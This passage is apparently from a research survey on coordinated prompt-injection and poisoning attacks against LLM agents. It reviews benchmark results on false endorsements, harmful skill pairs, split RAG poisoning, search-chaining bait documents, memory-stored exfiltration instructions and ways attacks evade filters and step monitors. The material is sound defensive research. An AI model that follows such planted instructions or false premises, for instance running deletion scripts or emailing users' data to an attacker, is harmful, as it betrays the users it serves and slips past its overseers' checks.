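*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of a false reason with its benchmark, SCR-Bench. In one part, an agent received a request to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. In half of the trials, a skill that appeared to do security reviews had already endorsed the installation. The request was the same with and without the endorsement, so the endorsement should account for any difference in the results.

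| Model | Harmful installations without endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 1.1% | 83.9% |

Each model made 401 installation decisions under each condition. The effect is much larger than the first file's effect in CoordPoison, probably because these models almost never installed the skill without an endorsement. In CoordPoison, the command often worked without the note, so adding a false reason could not raise the success rate as much.

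Xie and colleagues did not put the endorsement and the request in the same input, so their experiment shows that a false reason can overcome a refusal, but not that the reason has to come from a separate source. A separate source could matter, since a security review is more convincing when it does not seem to come from the skill under review.

Weaker reasons had less effect. In another part of the benchmark, ten models decided whether to approve 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. They approved 15.7% on average when the context was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it described a related task, and 34.0% when an earlier skill had also given strongly worded advice but not formal approval.

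The first of those increases involved no earlier skill. On 52 cases that met a stricter standard, models approved 18.4% of the time when an earlier skill supplied only plain findings, compared with 35.1% with the related description alone and 39.6% with the strong advice. So on these cases, most of the rise came from the models having relevant context, and the earlier skill's advice added only a few points. Results also varied widely between models. Kimi-K2's approvals rose from 47.3% with unrelated context to 88.4% with strong advice, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

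### Harm from combinations of safe skills

In CoordPoison, the attacker rewrites both files. Spera argues that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, and other researchers have measured how often skills that seem safe separately cause harm together.

A third part of SCR-Bench paired a skill that finds something, such as a file or a device, with a skill that acts on it. Across nine models, harm occurred in 33.6% of runs when the agent had both skills and a neutrally worded task, compared with none of the runs with the first skill alone and 1.4% with the second alone. The difference is partly due to the definition of success, which required the agent to act on the same target that the first skill had found. A single skill was unlikely to meet that condition.

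The rate with both skills varied widely between models. It was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 75.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 48.1% for GPT-5.5, but 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. For both Claude models, the combination was no more dangerous than the second skill alone.

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful combinations among existing published skills. From 4,000 skills, they chose 560 pairs whose combined abilities covered one of eight harmful behaviours, such as leaking passwords. In one example, the first skill loads a settings file that contains passwords, and the second sends any data it receives to an outside address. Each does a legitimate job, but an agent that passes the first skill's output to the second leaks the passwords.

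The researchers first tested pairs of these skills without changing them. When the prompt gave the agent some help connecting the two skills, the harmful behaviour occurred in 27.9% of pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt described only a harmless task, the rate was 17.0%. Randomly chosen pairs caused harm in 3.1% of cases under the same prompt, so the danger came mostly from deliberate selection. After the researchers also adjusted both skills to work together, the rate under the harmless prompt rose to 52.3%.

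Sets of files that cause harm together can pass scanners that check each file alone, as Zhou and colleagues found with three such tools.

In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the attacker chooses the skills and also supplies the task. The bidder in the earlier example controls neither the buyer's request nor the other files in the folder, so the rates under the harmless prompt are more relevant to document agents. Even those rates come from pairs that someone picked for a harmful purpose.

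*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a set of tests called SkillReact to estimate how common risky pairs of skills are in a whole collection. The researchers downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and used automatic rules to list what each could do. A skill failed if it had a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. The 651 skills that passed made 211,575 possible pairs, and in 22.25% of those pairs the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

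Most of these were false alarms. A person checked 200 of the flagged combinations, and the results suggest that about 18.2% were real risks (95% confidence interval: 11.3% to 27.4%). Wang and colleagues project that about 4% of all the pairs, or roughly 8,600, are risky. That figure depends on the judgement of one person, who had seen two language models' verdicts before deciding.

A pair that makes harm possible does not always lead an agent to cause it. Wang and colleagues directly asked models with various skills installed to download a suspicious script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. In CoordPoison, however, Sonnet ran harmful scripts in 44.4% of the screened cases when a skill file presented them as part of the job.

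The researchers then gave six other models the same request and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The risky pair did not make the models more willing to carry out an openly harmful request. However, this test did not cover the case where a combination would matter most, in which the user asks for something harmless and the skills lead the agent to the harm.

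## Coordinated documents in a searchable collection

In the attacks described so far, the agent usually opened every file the attack needed. In a large archive, the agent reads only what a search returns, so an attack that needs several documents works only if the search finds them. Attackers can make this more likely by planting spare documents or by using one document to steer the agent's next search. In the most direct test of steering, a chain of documents succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 19% when researchers merged the same text into one document. The evidence that coordinated documents evade filters better is more mixed.

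### How a search decides what the model reads

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from a document collection too large for its context window. When a user asks a question, a program called a retriever scores the documents for relevance. Some retrievers match words, while dense retrievers turn the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and find the closest ones. The software puts the few highest-scoring documents, called the top k, into the context, and the model answers from them.

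An agentic version can search repeatedly, reading the first results, deciding what is missing and writing another query. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that repeated searching makes it harder for an attacker to get a single planted page in front of the agent, because the attacker doesn't know what the agent will search for. But repeated searching also lets a document the agent has read influence its next search.

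As with the bid and its annex, an attack becomes less likely to succeed with each extra document it needs. If it needs three, and each independently has a 60% chance of reaching the top k results, the chance that all three appear is 0.6³, or 21.6%.

Redundant documents avoid this problem because no particular one has to appear. If any one of three is enough, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. If the attacker plants five weak documents and needs any three of them, the chance is 68.3%. An attacker who needs three different pieces can plant three copies of each, and the chance that all three pieces appear is then (1 − 0.4³)³ = 82%.

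In real searches, documents are not retrieved independently of each other. Documents written for the same question tend to appear together, which helps the attacker, but they also compete for a fixed number of places in the results.

### Two documents that are both needed

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, split a false answer between two documents, so that neither contained it and the model had to infer it from both. One document stated a false fact about something similar to the subject of the question, and the other claimed that the two were the same in that respect. In the bid comparison, one document might give a false price for last year's contract and another state that this year's price is unchanged.

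The attacker could add documents and query the system but not see inside it. The researchers planted two documents per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, and the retriever returned ten passages for each question. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the attacker's false answer 88% of the time on Natural Questions, 90% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO, three public question sets.

The need to retrieve both documents barely hindered the attack. Each of three retrievers ranked both documents in the top ten results for at least 95% of questions, because the attacker had put the expected question at the top of each document and its keywords at the bottom. Rewording the question made almost no difference. An attacker who could not guess the subject of the question would presumably do much worse.

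The high success rates owed more to the ending added to each document than to splitting. These endings vouched for the document's reliability or encouraged the model to make the connection, and the attacker could use up to 25 queries per question to find ones that worked. Without them, success fell to 42%, 66% and 40%. Zhang and colleagues also tested three attacks that put the complete false answer, or an instruction to give it, in each of two documents. The best of these reached 55%, 80% and 51%, so the split attack did better only with tuned endings.

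Extra copies still helped where there was room for improvement. On MS-MARCO, planting five versions instead of one of the document with the false fact raised the success rate from 84% to 97%.

### Several documents that each push a little

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes an attack in which no single document is essential. The attacker can add documents to one or more of the databases a system searches, and plants five short ones for each question. About a fifth of each document supports the false answer, and the rest is ordinary text on the subject. One document might emphasise details that make the false answer plausible, another might treat it as background knowledge, and a third might state it briefly.

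The researchers used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, three retrievers, and two models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b. They also varied k and the number of databases, for 108 configurations in all. A regression then estimated how much each setting changed the attack success rate, with the other settings held constant:

| Change in the setup | Effect on attack success, in percentage points |
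|---|---|
| Planting documents in both of two databases instead of one | +11.0 |
| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Adding a second, clean database | −8.4 |
| Retrieving five documents instead of two | +7.6 |
| Using a graph-based retriever instead of keyword matching | −6.4 |

The pattern fits the idea that weak signals add up. A larger k leaves room for more planted documents, and a clean database supplies competing evidence. However, the study's main retrieval measure records only whether at least one planted document appeared, not how many. One of the five documents also states the false answer fairly directly and may account for much of the effect, but the researchers do not report testing it alone.

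Pereira and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of direct poisoning, *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026), in which a planted passage stated the false answer openly. They describe the two attacks as similarly successful. The graph-based retriever cut the chance of retrieving a planted document by 17 percentage points in the direct attack but by only 7 in the distributed one. This difference may come from the number of planted documents rather than how the attacker divided the message, since the distributed attack's five documents give the retriever more chances to pick one.

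Retrieving more documents per search (a larger k) does not always help the attacker. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) argues that once a search has returned all the planted documents, retrieving more adds only harmless ones, which can dilute the attack. Pereira and colleagues planted five documents and never retrieved more than five, so their tests could not show this effect.

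Planted documents can fill all the top search results. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) wrote documents that each contained a question's terms and a complete false claim. The number of these documents in the top ten results rose in step with the number planted, from one to ten. When they filled all ten places, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false claim for 88% of the targeted questions.

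Each planted document passed an upload check that rejects documents matching too many different questions. Checking uploads as a group did not solve the problem because the planted documents looked like a legitimate batch on a narrow subject. The best classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a detector that also used information from the searches caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate.

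### Leading an agent from one search to the next

An attacker can also have the agent collect the documents one at a time. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, assumed an attacker who can publish pages that the agent's search tool indexes, and who can watch the queries and reasoning steps that some products display. The attack has three stages:

1. A bait document matches a query that the agent is likely to write. It tells the agent to search for an invented name.
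2. Linking documents come up for that name, since nothing else in the collection mentions it, and send the agent on to further searches.
3. A final document tells the agent to output the attacker's chosen text.

The researchers planted five bait documents for each query they had observed and wrote five versions of each later document. They tested 100 questions that require combining facts from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. The table gives average success over the three datasets. In the merged version, every planted document contained the text of all three stages. The last column uses the best of seven existing attacks on each dataset, none of which relied on a chain of searches.

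| Model | Full chain | No linking documents | Merged into one document | Best existing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0% | 45.3% | 25.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.0% | 51.3% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.3% | 29.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 38.3% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| Average | 52.7% | 34.5% | 18.6% | 21.7% |

The chain beat the merged document on every model and dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the chain, because its figures use the number of linking documents that worked best in each case. With the number fixed at two, average success was still 49%. The merged document also kept directions written for a series of searches, so an attacker who designed a single document from the start could probably do better. On Qwen2.5-32B, the best existing attack came within about three points of the chain, a gap that could be due to chance.

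Attacks with two or more linking documents succeeded more often than those with one or none, whereas in the earlier example the odds fell as the chain grew. Average success was about 34% with no linking documents or one, 49% with two, 51% with three and 48% with four. Once the agent searches for an invented name, no real documents compete with the planted ones, so each later retrieval is close to certain. The first step is the difficult one, because the bait has to outrank real documents and persuade the agent to change course. Choi and colleagues suggest that the extra searches help the attack because they draw the agent further from the user's question, giving it less chance to recover.

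When the attacker could not see the agent's reasoning and queries, the attack's average success rate fell from 51% to 35% on QwQ-32B and from 38% to 27% on DeepSeek-R1-32B.

The attack is split across several documents, but each is harmful on its own. The bait documents are written as system notices telling the agent to drop its task, and the final document contains the attacker's full demand. A per-file check would therefore have far more to detect here than in Pereira and colleagues' documents. All four models are open models from 2024 or early 2025, so the success rates may not hold for current agents.

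### Results against filters

Choi and colleagues tested two defences that change the prompt, Sandwich and Spotlighting, and a filter, RAGDefender, that removes suspicious documents after each search. They did not test the merged document against these defences, so the closest comparison is again with the best existing attack in each case. The table shows averages across all four models and three datasets.

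| Defence | Full chain | Best existing attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 21.7% |
| Sandwich | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Spotlighting | 25.3% | 10.9% |
| RAGDefender | 29.3% | 18.7% |

The chain had a higher average success rate than the existing attacks under every defence because its success rate was much higher without any defence. It was no better at evading the filter, since RAGDefender cut its success rate by almost half and that of the existing attacks by only about a seventh.

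An OpenAI content moderation service, which checks for harmful content rather than hijacking, missed the chain. It flagged none of the chain's reasoning traces from the two models that ran in the simpler agent framework, but at least three-quarters of the traces from the existing attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' two-document attack shows a similar pattern. Across five filters and three datasets, it succeeded more often than all three undivided attacks in 14 of the 15 combinations. They also measured how many attacks that worked without a filter still worked with one. This is a better measure of evasion, and the two-document attack led on it in only seven combinations. Its advantage was consistent against one filter, RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge the retrieved text. About 55% of the split attacks still worked against that filter, compared with at most 30% of the undivided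 ones. This is the clearest sign in these studies that dividing a false claim can hide it from a filter, although the tuned endings may have contributed.

Pereira and colleagues also argue that their documents are harder to detect, but they did not test a working filter. Their scoring formula gives a sentence 45 points out of 100 for stating the false answer, so documents designed to state it less often scored lower. The formula also needs both the correct and the false answer, which a real filter would not have.

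Near-copies can be easier to filter out because they form a recognisable group. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed ten documents per question to avoid forming such a group. Each document combines harmless text on the subject with text supporting the false answer, and software replaces words in the harmless part to make the ten less alike. Unlike many earlier attacks, the documents do not repeat the user's question.

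The researchers compared this attack with PoisonedRAG, which also plants ten documents, and CorruptRAG, which normally plants one. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, first against a simple check that removes documents containing the user's question, then against TrustRAG, which looks for tight clusters among the retrieved documents.

| Attack | Documents per question | Success against question check | Success against TrustRAG |
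|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| CorruptRAG | 10 | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 75.2% | 29.1% |

Ten copies of CorruptRAG's document did much worse against TrustRAG than a single copy. Ten camouflaged documents did no better than the single copy, but they got past the question check, which stopped nearly all of the other documents. That check might also stop Zhang and colleagues' documents, since they begin with the expected question.

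Whether CamoDocs outperformed PoisonedRAG depended on the dataset. Across seven defences, CamoDocs averaged 61% success on HotpotQA with the same model, compared with 44% for PoisonedRAG. PoisonedRAG did better on Natural Questions (42% to 32%) and MS-MARCO (43% to 25%). On HotpotQA, CamoDocs also worked against newer commercial models, averaging 62% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the word replacements leave part of each document garbled, so a person reading one might notice.

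TrustRAG was the strongest of the seven defences, but it can also remove harmless documents. On a set of questions about invented news events, which a model cannot answer from memory, it removed 91% of the retrieved documents even when there was no attack, and the share of correct answers fell from 29% to 6%. A model searching a buyer's archive likewise has no other source for the prices in the bids.

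### False answers and unwanted actions

All of these studies measured what the system wrote. Choi and colleagues repeated their test with a database command as the target text, and the agents produced it in 17% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The agents only had to write the command, and nothing ran it. An agent that repeats a planted command in an answer might still refuse to run it through a tool, or a check on actions might stop it.

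The findings about retrieval should carry over to agents with tools, because the search happens before the model decides what to do. Whether the attacker wants the agent to report a false price or send an email, the planted documents first have to reach the context, and the same retrieval settings affect how many do. The attack in *KidnapRAG* already involves a tool call, since searching is one. *FORGE* (2026) describes a similar attack on research agents, in which one early document changes the research plan so that later rounds bring in more planted evidence.

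The success rates are less likely to carry over to actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Those actions usually require the agent to follow an outsider's instruction, which some models now rarely do. A false fact contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in documents does little to make it reject one. Checks on the agent's actions also don't catch a false answer, because giving one doesn't involve any of the actions they screen.

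A false fact can also turn an action the user requested into an unwanted one. Suppose the buyer tells the agent to send the summary to the evaluation coordinator, and several planted documents give the bidder's address as the coordinator's. The agent would send the summary to the bidder while following its user's instruction, even if no document contained a command. None of these studies tested such a case.

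## Attacks that unfold over successive steps or sessions

An attacker can spread a goal over time as well as over files. Each action the agent takes then looks like part of its task, but the sequence as a whole does harm. In tests on agents that operate a computer, the best of these attacks did far better than a blunt single instruction. Much of that success came from revising the attacks, however, and a well-revised single instruction sometimes worked equally well. An instruction delivered in a single email and stored in the agent's memory was more reliable. With no defence, it worked in up to 100% of tests after 100 harmless sessions.

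### Harm that lies in the sequence

Suppose the buyer's agent in the bid comparison can also manage shared folders. It creates a folder for questions about the tender, saves the comparison there, and later sends every bidder a link to the folder. Buyers routinely do each of these things, but together they show every bidder its competitors' prices. A check that judges each action alone finds nothing unusual, so detecting the leak requires keeping track of what the agent put in the folder.

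A bidder who wants this result could write all three requests in one bid, spread them over several files, or plant one in the agent's memory for later use.

### StepJack's trail of linked pages

Borealis AI's *StepJack* benchmark, which Chang and colleagues singled out for its multi-payload attacks, targets computer-use agents, which read a screen and control a mouse and keyboard. According to Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, a language model proposes ways to divide a harmful goal into steps. Other models score each proposal on whether the steps still achieve the goal and whether each step looks safe on its own, and the first model uses the scores to revise its proposals. A test agent then receives the best candidates as ordinary user requests, to confirm that an agent can carry them out.

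In StepJack, the attacker places the steps in linked forum posts, and the agent follows the links from one post to the next. This makes it both a multi-step and a multi-payload attack. In its test, however, the agent receives the steps from a user, whom it should obey, so passing the test does not show that an agent would follow the same steps if they came from a stranger.

The benchmark runs on a forum and on the file-sharing service ownCloud. It divides goals into two or three steps, with and without urgent wording, and includes one-step attacks for comparison. The agent may take up to 15 actions per attack step, or 45 for a three-step attack.

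Xiong and colleagues ran StepJack against three models on 50 cases from *RedTeamCUA*, a test environment that combines a virtual computer with copies of web platforms. The attacks' goals included deleting files, changing permissions and sending out data. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task. The models had only their built-in defences.

The researchers compared StepJack with three attacks that put the whole injection in one forum comment. The first used a fixed, urgently worded instruction. The second, MUZZLE, revises its instruction for each case. The third, the researchers' own method SIR, also analyzes why the agent refused and applies the findings to later cases.

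| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| MUZZLE | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| StepJack | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| SIR | 54% | 24% | 28% |

StepJack was the only one of the three older attacks that did not do worse on the newer models. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because those models' defences look for a single suspicious payload. But StepJack succeeded five, six and seven times on the three models, so the apparent rise could easily be chance. In total, it succeeded in 18 of 150 cases, compared with 14 for MUZZLE and 10 for the fixed instruction.

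SIR succeeded in 53 cases without splitting its attack between inputs. Its advantage was that the attack could be tried on the target up to ten times and revised using each failure, while StepJack's attacks were revised without the target. The result suggests that an attacker who can watch an agent refuse has more to gain from refining one comment than from using StepJack's method, but it doesn't show that splitting is useless.

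### Conartist's false premises

Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conartist*, built a multi-step attack in which the attacker also learns from the target's behavior. After seeing one agent write a script containing commands to delete files but refuse to run it, they planted a false error in an application log and added a README file that presented the script as the necessary repair. The agent then ran the script. As in CoordPoison, a false reason in one file supported a harmful action requested in another.

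Conartist automates this approach. An attacking model plants a false statement of fact where the agent is likely to read it, looks for signs that the agent accepted it, and then adds a request that depends on it. If the agent objects, the attacking model changes the statement, its location or its timing. It also records what the agent checks before taking a risky action and uses this in later attempts. The attack can therefore use several inputs, some of which appear only after the agent starts work. Rong and colleagues do not report how many of the successful attacks needed more than one input.

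Their benchmark, ClawBench, contains 576 cases for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, across 11 settings, including email, databases and documents. Each method had up to three attempts per case. The researchers describe no separate filter in these tests, but the agents often investigated suspicious requests on their own.

| Attack | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
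| Single direct instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed multi-step attack | 3.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| StepJack | 8.5% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| MUZZLE | 17.7% | 11.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Conartist | 32.1% | 22.9% | 21.4% | 17.2% |

The zeros in the top row make the multi-step attacks look more effective than they are, because the direct instruction stated the harmful goal openly. MUZZLE is a fairer single-instruction control, since it revises its wording in response to the agent. Conartist beat MUZZLE by 12 to 14 percentage points, but dividing a goal into steps was not enough by itself, since StepJack and the fixed multi-step attack did worse than MUZZLE on every model.

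The researchers' adaptation of StepJack may have weakened it. They converted its steps into an instruction payload and placed it in the test environment, apparently as one input instead of a trail of linked pages, so on this benchmark it was probably a multi-step attack but not a multi-file one. About a third of StepJack's attacks also failed at the planning stage. On GPT-5.4, 20 of the 401 attacks that reached the agent succeeded (5%). Agents completed the user's task in 53–65% of StepJack cases, compared with 87–92% of Conartist cases, so the extra steps often distracted them without causing the intended harm.

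Conartist's lead nearly disappeared in the documents setting, the one closest to the bid comparison. Across the four models, Conartist succeeded in 32 of 208 cases and MUZZLE in 28. On Qwen3.5-Plus, MUZZLE succeeded in 15 cases and Conartist in 11.

The attack also depended heavily on feedback. When Rong and colleagues stopped Conartist from adapting its false statements, its success rate on Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 32.1% to 1.9%. In another test, the attacker had to reuse earlier strategies without seeing the agent's actions or knowing the user's exact task, much like a bidder who submits files and waits. The attack succeeded 3.7% of the time when the researchers had altered the user's goal and 2.8% when they had assigned tasks at random.

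The clearest test with a guardrail used 24 forum cases from *RedTeamCUA*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran behind a provider's check that scanned each new screenshot for injections and returned a refusal if it found one. Conartist still succeeded in four cases (16.7%). The researchers do not report a run without the check, so the result doesn't show how many attacks it stopped. The check also seems to have disrupted users' tasks. The agent completed 41.7% of them overall, and none when the attack was a direct instruction or a fixed sequence.

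Saban (2026) found much stronger resistance in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, which tested handwritten attack templates on web tasks. None of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 2%. Saban notes that the high success rates in recent papers, from 42% to 98%, come mostly from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each study.

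This fits part of the Conartist results. GPT-5.4 resisted every web-browsing attack in ClawBench, including all 56 of Conartist's. But the fixed multi-step attack succeeded against the same model in 17 of 52 travel-booking cases.

### An instruction that waits in memory

Rehberger used a biography of Einstein to show that one document could plant an instruction in Copilot's memory for a later conversation. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work and how long the instruction lasts.

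One attack targets a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker sends a single email containing an instruction, which the assistant stores in its memory when the user asks it to read the inbox. The instruction has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive topic (finance, health, law, tax or identity). The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

A single payload contains the whole attack. In later sessions, the software places the stored instruction in the system prompt, so a filter on incoming email has nothing new to inspect. Models also tend to trust the system prompt more than a tool's output.

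The researchers tested four kinds of memory:

- An explicit list, which the agent edits with a tool and receives in full at every turn.
- Extracted facts, which a second model distils from each exchange. A search returns the ten most relevant.
- A searchable transcript, which software cuts into chunks. A search returns the best eight.
- A long context window, which holds the recent history and drops the oldest text when it fills up.

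In the Trojan Hippo study, an automated search wrote the attack emails, with up to 40 rounds of revision. The attacker knew the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory. The researchers then tested each finished attack on new conversations, and each reported rate comes from 60 runs. *Divide and Inject* counted a success at any point in the search, so the Trojan Hippo rates are a better estimate of how often a finished attack works.

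The table shows attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro when the sensitive topic came up after 100 harmless sessions. A dash means the defence did not apply to that kind of memory.

| Memory defence | Explicit list | Extracted facts | Searchable transcript | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Store only the user's own messages | – | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Store nothing from sessions that read email | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
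| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Block sending after contact with outside text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini 15% of the time with the explicit list and 60–85% of the time with the other kinds of memory. The length limit was the only defence that let any attacks through, and it did so 15% of the time with the searchable transcript.

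The attack's success depended on what the harmless sessions contained and did not decline steadily as their number grew. When the researchers reordered the sessions 20 times for the context-window memory, the attack reached 100% success in 14 runs and did much worse in the others.

With the length limit, splitting an instruction hurt the attacker. The limit can cut an injection off or break it into separate memories, so that a search returns the part about tax but not the part about sending an email. Attack success fell by more than half with both kinds of memory that rely on search. The limit did not protect Gemini's explicit list, which the agent always receives in full. An attacker can also get around the limit by writing an instruction short enough to fit.

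The defence in the bottom row labels text from outside sources and keeps the label when that text enters memory. A session that reads outside text or retrieves a labelled memory can no longer send email. Chang and colleagues warn that defences based on a text's source can fail against this kind of attack, because a stored rule may return later as trusted guidance. The block on email is no longer guaranteed if the agent rewrites outside text into an unlabelled memory.

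All the defences made the assistant less useful. With the searchable transcript, Gemini completed an average of 99% of harmless tasks without a defence, 89% with the length limit or with only the user's messages stored, and 71% with either of the other two defences. Both of those made at least one type of task impossible. Under the sending block, for example, the assistant could not read an email and then reply to it. The buyer's agent would have the same problem if it had to read bids and then email a summary.

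### Reasoning that outlives the injected text

An injection can also persist within a single session, in the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent reads the annex and writes in its working notes that the summary must go to the evaluation coordinator. If a filter later deletes the injected sentence from the annex, the note is still there.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an injection can defeat a defence that cleans files after the agent has read them. By the time the agent proposes a harmful action, it has usually written reasoning that uses the injection to justify that action. If the defence removes the injected text but leaves the reasoning, the agent may produce the same command on its next attempt.

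In the earlier notation, the context contains the system prompt s, the user's message u and the outside data d. Let d′ be the cleaned data, r the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the original data, and a the harmful action. The defence is meant to make P(a | s, u, d′) small. But the agent chooses its action with probability P(a | s, u, d′, r), which can stay high because r still contains a reason to take a.

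To fix this, Kim and colleagues replace all the reasoning that followed the injection with a neutral placeholder, so the agent has to make a new plan from the user's request and the cleaned data. A filter that cleans a file before the agent first reads it avoids the problem, but only if it detects the injection at that point.

Multi-step attacks make this kind of cleaning harder because the agent produces more text of its own. In Conartist, a false premise that the agent accepts early can support several later decisions, each with its own written justification. Replacing the reasoning in the context also does not remove notes the agent has saved elsewhere, such as the workspace file in CoordPoison or an entry in long-term memory.

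### Safety over longer interactions

Benchmarks of long interactions have mostly found agents to be vulnerable, but they provide less evidence that length itself is the cause. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 644 test cases in 28 environments, covering five types of attack, including gradual changes to an agent's objective, chains of tool calls and memory poisoning. They found that agents were highly susceptible and that defences designed for single-turn interactions did not reliably stop the attacks. Another 2026 benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, covers tool-using agents over several turns, and its paper has a similar conclusion in its title, *Unsafer in Many Turns*.

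To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would have to give the same agent the same goal in one turn and over several, with equal attacker effort.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* is a closer comparison, although it concerns how work is divided between agents, not the number of turns. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks in which the user's instructions are harmless but carrying them out can cause harm. Most computer-use agents caused the harm in over 90% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% of cases when working alone and 92.7% in a multi-agent system. One likely reason for the increase is that each agent in such a system receives only part of the task, so it has less evidence that the whole task is harmful.

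The same study found that safety defences rarely re-engage once an agent has started work. The newer models in ClawBench did not entirely fit this pattern. Rong and colleagues found that in about 63% of MUZZLE's failures, the agent had questioned or checked something suspicious during the task.

### How much extra steps help a monitor

More steps also give a monitor more chances to catch an attack. If a monitor catches each of n malicious steps with probability p, independently of the others, it catches the attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 20% chance at each step, it would catch about 67% of five-step attacks (1 − 0.8⁵).

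Splitting an attack into steps helps it evade detection only if the chance of catching at least one step is lower than the chance of catching the undivided attack. Suppose a guardrail catches a complete instruction 90% of the time. If detection at each step is independent, a five-step version is harder to catch only when the chance of detection per step is below about 37%. The agent also has to follow every step. If it follows each one 80% of the time, again independently, it completes all five only 33% of the time.

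The 67% figure is too high if the monitor tends to miss every step for the same reason. In the shared-folder example, if the monitor has no information that the folder contains competitors' prices, it is likely to approve the folder, the file and the link. If a monitor has a 40% chance of catching each step in half of all attacks and no chance in the other half, its average chance per step is still 20%, but it catches only 46% of five-step attacks. If it catches either every step of an attack or none, the extra steps don't improve detection and the figure is 20%.

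An adaptive attacker pushes the monitor towards that extreme by rewording an attack until the monitor consistently misses it. Earlier steps can also make later ones look more acceptable. In CoordPoison, for example, agents almost stopped refusing once the false note from a previous session was in place.

Dependence between steps can help the defender too. A monitor that keeps a history gains evidence with each action, so it may become more likely to detect an attack as the attack proceeds. In an example from *StepGuard* (2026), a step-level monitor located the violation at the step where the agent used text from a tweet to change a network's configuration, not at the tweet itself.

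An alarm also has to come before the harm. If the damage occurs at the third of five steps, only the first three checks can catch the attack in time, and the chance that they do is 49%, down from 67% with all five. In one Conartist case, the agent recognised the injection only after it had read a database table of secret keys. In another, the agent did what the attacker wanted by opening a link to check whether a message was genuine.

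Harmless tasks also have many steps, and each step can set off a false alarm. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks.

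## Defences that examine files together or test which text caused an action

A check that receives all the files together has every part of a divided attack in its input. Other defences remove or change some of the text and test whether the agent still proposes the same action. Several of these methods reduce the success rate of standard injections to nearly zero. However, the main experiments on the five defences described here do not include an attack that needs payloads in two files. Tests that remove one file at a time should work well when the attack needs both parts, but poorly when either part is enough on its own.

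### The cost of comparing files

Suppose the buyer's folder has 40 files. Inspecting each file separately takes 40 checks, while inspecting every pair takes 40 × 39 / 2 = 780. If each check has a 1% chance of flagging harmless material, checking pairs raises the expected number of false alarms per folder from 0.4 to 7.8. Getting back to 0.4 would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per pair, and a threshold that strict would miss more attacks.

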